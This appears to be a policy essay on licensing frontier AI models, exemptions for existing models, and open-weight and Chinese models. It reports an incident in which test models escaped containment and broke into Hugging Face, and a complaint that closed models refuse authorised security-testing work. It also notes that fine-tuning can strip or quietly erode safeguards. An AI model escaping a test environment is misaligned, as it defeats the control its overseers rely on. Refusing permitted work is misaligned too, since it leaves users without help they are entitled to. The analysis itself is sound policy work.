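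Revoking a licence before it expires is harder. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident without first considering whether they might be at fault. A developer could probably demand a hearing on similar grounds. But courts make exceptions for emergencies, and have let officials seize diseased food before hearing the owner's side. Mark and Scher expect courts to make the same exception for an AI model that poses an imminent danger.

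By this reasoning, a permanent exemption would give incumbents a stronger legal position than a temporary one. A developer allowed to sell a model until a fixed date has little basis for expecting to sell it longer. Entrants would have trouble challenging either exemption, since the Supreme Court rejected a competitor's challenge to a grandfather clause in *New Orleans v. Dukes*.

Mark and Scher leave open whether the government would have to compensate a developer for restricting a model's release. Property owners rarely win such claims against regulation, and a developer's claim would probably be even weaker because frontier models are replaced so quickly. If a developer has two years to earn back its investment and most customers have switched to newer models by then, it loses little when the exemption ends.

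### Would licensing entrench the leading companies?

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that licensing could disproportionately burden companies with fewer resources and leave market power with a handful of rich ones. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier.

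The usual reply is that the cost of computing power already keeps most companies out. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of developing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Of the thirteen models that set a record on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI made ten, Google DeepMind made two and Anthropic made one. No American statute required a licence during this period, so licensing can't explain that concentration.

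A licence can still harm a start-up when computing costs are high, because delay could make those costs harder to bear. Suppose a start-up spends $500 million developing a model and $10 million on the tests and paperwork for a licence, which adds only 2% to its costs. If it also spends $40 million a month on staff and computers, a six-month wait costs another $240 million while it has nothing to sell. An incumbent with an exempt model can pay its staff from current sales.

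Some newcomers have also come close to the frontier despite the cost. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157, about 5 points below the record. The best model released that month by the start-up Thinking Machines was 12 points below the record. A six-month delay, with rivals still releasing models, would have widened these gaps to about 12 and 19 points. Cheaper training methods could bring more companies this close, and licensing would then make up more of the barrier to entry.

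So the reply is right about the present market but does not answer the objection to a slow licensing regime. Thomas's findings on small drug companies also suggest that ending exemptions would not be enough to protect entrants.

Approval rules could also take effect too early. Stanford HAI notes that an agency could need months or years to set its criteria and build its capacity. If the law banned unapproved releases before the agency could test anything, the models already on sale would face no new competitors, just as existing industrial banks faced none during the freeze on new ones. *Certified Safe* recommends several preparatory steps before approval rules apply to frontier models.

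### Four ways to treat incumbents

Legislators could give incumbents a permanent exemption, a transition period, a growth cap or no exemption. The table assumes a six-month review and an entrant that finishes a model as capable as the incumbents' best on the day the law takes effect. Incumbents must also wait for approval of new models, unless the firm itself is exempt.

| Design | Entrant's gap after six months | Which models escape review | Main weakness |
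|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption for firms | 7 points, and again for each later model | All of the incumbents' models | The advantage does not fade |
| Permanent exemption for existing models | None, or 4 points if incumbents patch their models at 8 points a year | Old models, until they leave the market | Developers may keep improving unreviewed models |
| Two-year transition period for existing models | The same | Old models, for up to two years | Incumbents may lobby for more time |
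| Exemption with a growth cap | The same, but incumbents can add few customers | Old models, with limited use | The cap does not measure danger |
| No exemption | None | None | Useful models may go offline until the agency approves them |

A growth cap would be easy to enforce, because the developer of a hosted model can count its users and the computing power they use. It would also limit growth much sooner than the 7% cap on nonbank banks did, since a popular AI service can grow by more than that in a month. Customers the incumbents turned away could go to approved competitors. But a cap does little against the worst risks, because a single user of a dangerous model could cause a disaster.

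Refusing to exempt existing products is more practical here than it was for medicines. The FDA's panels had to review thousands of old drugs, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. An agency could invite applications well before the law took effect and review the most capable existing models first. If it fell behind, however, officials would have to choose between shutting down services people rely on and postponing the law. Postponing it would exempt every model companies released in the meantime.

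A transition period with a fixed end date avoids most of that disruption. It should end on that date even if the agency has not finished its reviews. An exemption that lasts until the agency decides, like the one Coinbase had under New York's crypto licence, gives incumbents a reason to delay the decision.

An end date should also be easier to keep than it would have been for power plants. Utilities still had profitable boilers decades after 1970, while an AI developer will usually have replaced an exempt model within two years and so has little reason to fight for it. The main exceptions are old models inside other products, such as hiring software or medical devices, whose makers may want to keep them to avoid the expense of switching. Without an end date, these models are the most likely to stay in use for years without a review.

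## Which findings carry over to developers of open-weight models

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the export controls of June 2026 could have stopped the company from distributing them, but copies already downloaded would have kept working. An open release has "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put it in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Even if a legislature refuses to exempt an old open-weight model, people can therefore keep using it.

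### How far the law can reach a published model

The foreign-made routers that the FCC let Americans keep using in March 2026 are a fairly close parallel to model weights that people already have, except that routers wear out and weights don't. If a tenth of the remaining routers fail each year, 100 million will fall to about 35 million after ten years. An old model could even gain users after a ban, because anyone who has a copy of the weights can make another for almost nothing.

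People can also alter a model far more easily than a router. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from the newest open model by the Chinese company Zhipu.

A ban would still have some effect, because officials can reach many of the people who hold copies.

| Who holds a copy | What officials could achieve |
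|---|---|
| The developer | Stop it from distributing and updating the model |
| Download sites and cloud companies | Make them remove the model |
| Businesses that use it in their products | Make them switch, if anyone knows what they are running |
| Private users, criminals and people abroad | Very little |

So a ban would mostly remove users who obey the law, just as the rules on e-cigarettes mostly kept out sellers who obeyed them. Private licence terms are even weaker. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models even though Meta's licence prohibited it.

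An old open model loses users when a better one appears. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, and the gap has narrowed since. As long as newer open models keep arriving, most users will abandon an exempt open model about as quickly as they would an exempt closed one. If the law blocked the newer models, the exempt one could stay in use much longer.

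### Who is responsible for a derived model

A company could download an exempt model, fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) and release the result as a version of the original. Makers of surgical meshes reached the market in a similar way, by declaring each new mesh equivalent to an older one, but they had to apply to the FDA each time. Someone who fine-tunes an open model needs no permission unless a law requires it, and the changes can be large.

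The number of derived models is also far larger. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). No agency could review each of these, and most are probably harmless. But if they all inherited exempt status, anyone could create a new exempt model by modifying an existing one.

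Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the "provider" of a new one, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Companies often can't find out the original figure. In that case, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is one of the most powerful models, which the AI Act treats as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

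For an original that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵. Three hypothetical modifiers show what it catches:

| Modification | Operations | Share of original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist removes the safeguards | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.01% | No |
| A software firm adapts the model to hospital records | 3 × 10²³ | 1% | No |
| A laboratory retrains it heavily to write code | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |

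The threshold sensibly exempts the software firm, which could hardly document a model that somebody else built. But it also exempts the hobbyist's version, which falls far below it and may be the most dangerous of the three. Successive modifications can also add up without any company crossing the threshold. If three companies in turn each add 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, the last model has had 90% more training than the first.

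Özcan and colleagues describe research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small changes that seemed harmless. Standard tests often failed to detect the damage. This is a further reason to doubt that the size of a change is a good guide to its risk. A test of what the new version can do would be a better modification trigger, though an agency could apply it only to the most capable or most widely used derivatives.

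The developer of an old open model could stop offering it in Europe instead of meeting the August 2027 deadline at the end of the EU's transition period. Derived versions would still be in circulation, and most of the people who made them would have no duties under these rules. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges part of this problem. Because developers can't easily monitor an open model after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning those who will build on the model.

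### Entry without training a model

Open weights let a small company skip the cost of training a frontier model and compete on what it builds with one. They also create competition among hosts, the companies that run models for others. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains that anyone with servers can offer an open model, so hosts undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of the computing.

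Open weights change who gains from an exemption. When the law makes new power plants expensive, the owner of an exempt plant can charge more because nobody else may use that plant. But nobody can charge much extra for an exempt open model, since any rival can download it. If the law blocks newer open models, the gains go mainly to companies that sell closed ones.

A licensing regime could block developers of open-weight models even if it applied the same test to everyone. A closed model that can write working cyberattacks might pass because its developer filters requests and watches for misuse. The same model would probably fail if its weights were open, because users could run it without the filters. AI Frontiers argues that licensing, export controls and liability rules all burden open developers more, who cannot control their models after release. It adds that exemptions for cheaper models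 help only until an open model approaches the frontier.

A hypothetical law exempts existing open models and requires new models to have a licence, which only closed ones obtain. When it takes effect, the best closed model scores 165 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the best open one scores 160. If both kinds would otherwise have improved by 14 points a year, then after eighteen months the best closed model will score 186 and the best open one would have scored 181. Under the law, the best open model stays at 160, plus any gains from fine-tuning. A company that depends on open models is then up to 26 points behind, instead of 5.

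That company could rent a closed model instead, but some users can't send their data to an outside provider. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm that uses both open and closed models, gives classified and legally privileged material as examples. It also mentions security testers, because closed models often refuse to do their authorised work. These users would have to stay on the old model, much as utilities kept their old boilers.

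Old models can be less secure as well as less capable. Suppose attackers succeed in hijacking an old open model in 30% of attempts and its successor in 10%. If 800 of the 1,000 companies using the old model switched to the successor, the average success rate across all 1,000 would fall to 14%. It would stay at 30% if the law blocked the successor. Fine-tuning the old model could close part of the gap, provided the law did not treat every security repair as a new model.

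### When withholding a release is worth the cost

The strongest reason to accept these costs is that nobody can reverse a bad release.

Suppose users lose 10 units of benefit for each month a model is under review. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance the model has a dangerous ability, which would do 5,000 units of harm if the weights were public. A review with an 80% chance of finding that ability prevents an expected loss of 80 units, so it is worth up to eight months' delay. If the developer keeps the weights and can withdraw the model quickly, the harm might be only 500 units. The same review then prevents an expected loss of 8 units and isn't worth even one month's delay. A longer review for open models may therefore be justified, even though it puts their developers at a disadvantage.

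The case for blocking a model is weaker if people can already get one with the same dangerous ability elsewhere, because blocking it prevents much less harm while users lose about as much. According to Mishcon de Reya, an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute lends this some support, suggesting that how close a model's dangerous abilities are to the frontier matters more than whether its weights are open.

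In August 2025, AI Frontiers found little evidence that open models had made a catastrophe more likely, and judged that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That judgement now looks out of date for hacking. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release in April.

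These dates also give a rough idea of what withholding a model achieves. About five months passed before anyone could download something comparable. That is long enough to repair many of the weaknesses such a model can find, if the people responsible for the software can use the model in the meantime, but withholding is not a permanent defence.

Withholding can also hurt defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Mishcon de Reya points out that these were closed models from a leading laboratory, which had reduced their safeguards for the test. Hugging Face's defenders were using commercial models that restricted the skills they needed. The incident shows that closed weights don't guarantee safety, though it leaves open what would have happened if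 attackers everywhere had had the same models.

A short review therefore seems justified for the most capable open models, mainly those that would be the first to offer a dangerous ability. Blocking models that are no more dangerous than those people can already download is much harder to defend. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. AI Frontiers argues for openness by default but would accept independent evaluation before release if necessary. They disagree more about what officials may do with a worrying result than about testing itself.

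### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. Its central claim was that "competition is what keeps the gains of AI broadly shared" (quoted in Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). The signatories also argued that open weights save customers from depending on a single provider. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the letter was published, but Anthropic did not.

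In a post setting out Anthropic's position, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers. He did not ask for a ban on open models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good.

Masnick replied that these measures would ban everything that makes open models good. He also argued that under restrictions, developers would build the next generation of software on Chinese models, because American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. Mishcon de Reya considered the security argument sound in principle and the exemption for small developers the right structure, but noted that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. It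 also thought AI companies should not set the thresholds on their own.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic has published no open models and competes with companies that have, while Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who wants to run one. The details of Anthropic's proposal matter more than its motives. If tests apply only to future releases, an agency couldn't compare a new model that failed with the open models already in circulation. Those older models can't be recalled, but by testing them too, the agency could learn whether blocking the new one would make any difference.

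In August the administration's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly left out open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported this the day after officials met the leading companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the White House had still not published the text, so the evidence for the exclusion comes from press reports. Park's *White House AI Framework Excludes Open-Weight Models From Federal Security Review* (2026), a less reliable account from a site that publishes machine-written articles, describes a 30-day review for closed models and a statement that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release.

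Such an exclusion depends on the type of model, not its age, so it is not a grandfather clause. If the details are right, it gives open developers only a small advantage, because the review of closed models is short. It is backwards from a safety standpoint, because officials would get an early look only at closed models, even though open models are the ones they couldn't later have taken offline.

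Whatever their wording, the bills in Congress would give officials more power before a release than after it. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. For an open model, the Commerce Secretary's power to block a release is most useful before the developer publishes the weights. An emergency order issued afterwards could bind the developer and American hosts, but would not reach private copies.

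The draft's eighteen-month delay is therefore more serious for open models than for closed ones. If Congress later changed its mind, it could still restrict a closed model released during the delay, but not an open one. At 14 points a year, the best open model could improve by 21 points before the tests began. The MONITOR Act's licensing requirement would raise the same problem if it started late.

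The July text of the FRONTIER Act addresses one way around a cut-off date by requiring a new launch report before the developer of an old closed model could publish its weights. This requirement is reasonable because publishing the weights changes the risk even if the model stays the same.

State rules would probably do little to fill the gaps. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states can add to. But if one state blocked an open release, its residents could still download a file published elsewhere, and the developer might publish from another state.

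Other proposals aim to increase the supply of American open models. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggests giving the leading laboratories the antitrust protection they want in order to cooperate against security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. These laboratories do not release even their older models openly, partly because they fear distillation. Unlike an exemption for old models, a schedule would give users a newer model to move to.

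### Chinese models already inside American products

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because these were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American systems. The House Select Committee on China announced the results under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*.

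IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models, and a measure of market concentration based on revenue would miss them.

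The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small telephone companies kept buying because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. They think AI models could be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and sell it inside another product without disclosing where it came from.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Replacing a model doesn't require work on masts, and running it on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, as the committees accept. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, far less than the years the chairmen fear. But DoorDash knows which models it uses, while a company that bought its software from a supplier may not, and finding the models could take longer than replacing them.

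*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen recommended, among other things, barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Any such rule must specify whether companies may keep the models they already use. The United States has recently taken both approaches, removing Huawei equipment already in use but allowing existing foreign-made routers to stay.

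Exempting only companies that already use a model would favour incumbents, which is the usual problem with grandfather clauses. Exempting the model's weights would avoid this, because newcomers could download them too. Suppose an exemption for existing users let an established rental platform keep running its customer service on a Chinese model for $1 million a year, while a new rival had to pay $4 million for a permitted one. The exemption would save the incumbent $3 million a year.

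It would also need a modification trigger. A company that customises a model may retrain it often, so officials would have to decide whether each retrained version still counts as the existing use. If switching to a newer Chinese model counted as a new use, the company would have a reason to keep the old one, including any security flaws.

Chinese developers may give users the same reason to keep using older models, even without an American law. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Neither step would affect copies already downloaded under earlier terms, so old versions would stay free while new ones became expensive or unavailable.

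A fixed transition period would suit companies that know which models they use. A year would give DoorDash twice the time it expects to need for its hardest replacement, and entrants and incumbents would face the same rule afterwards. Other companies can't replace models they don't know they have, so their suppliers would first have to disclose which models their products contain.
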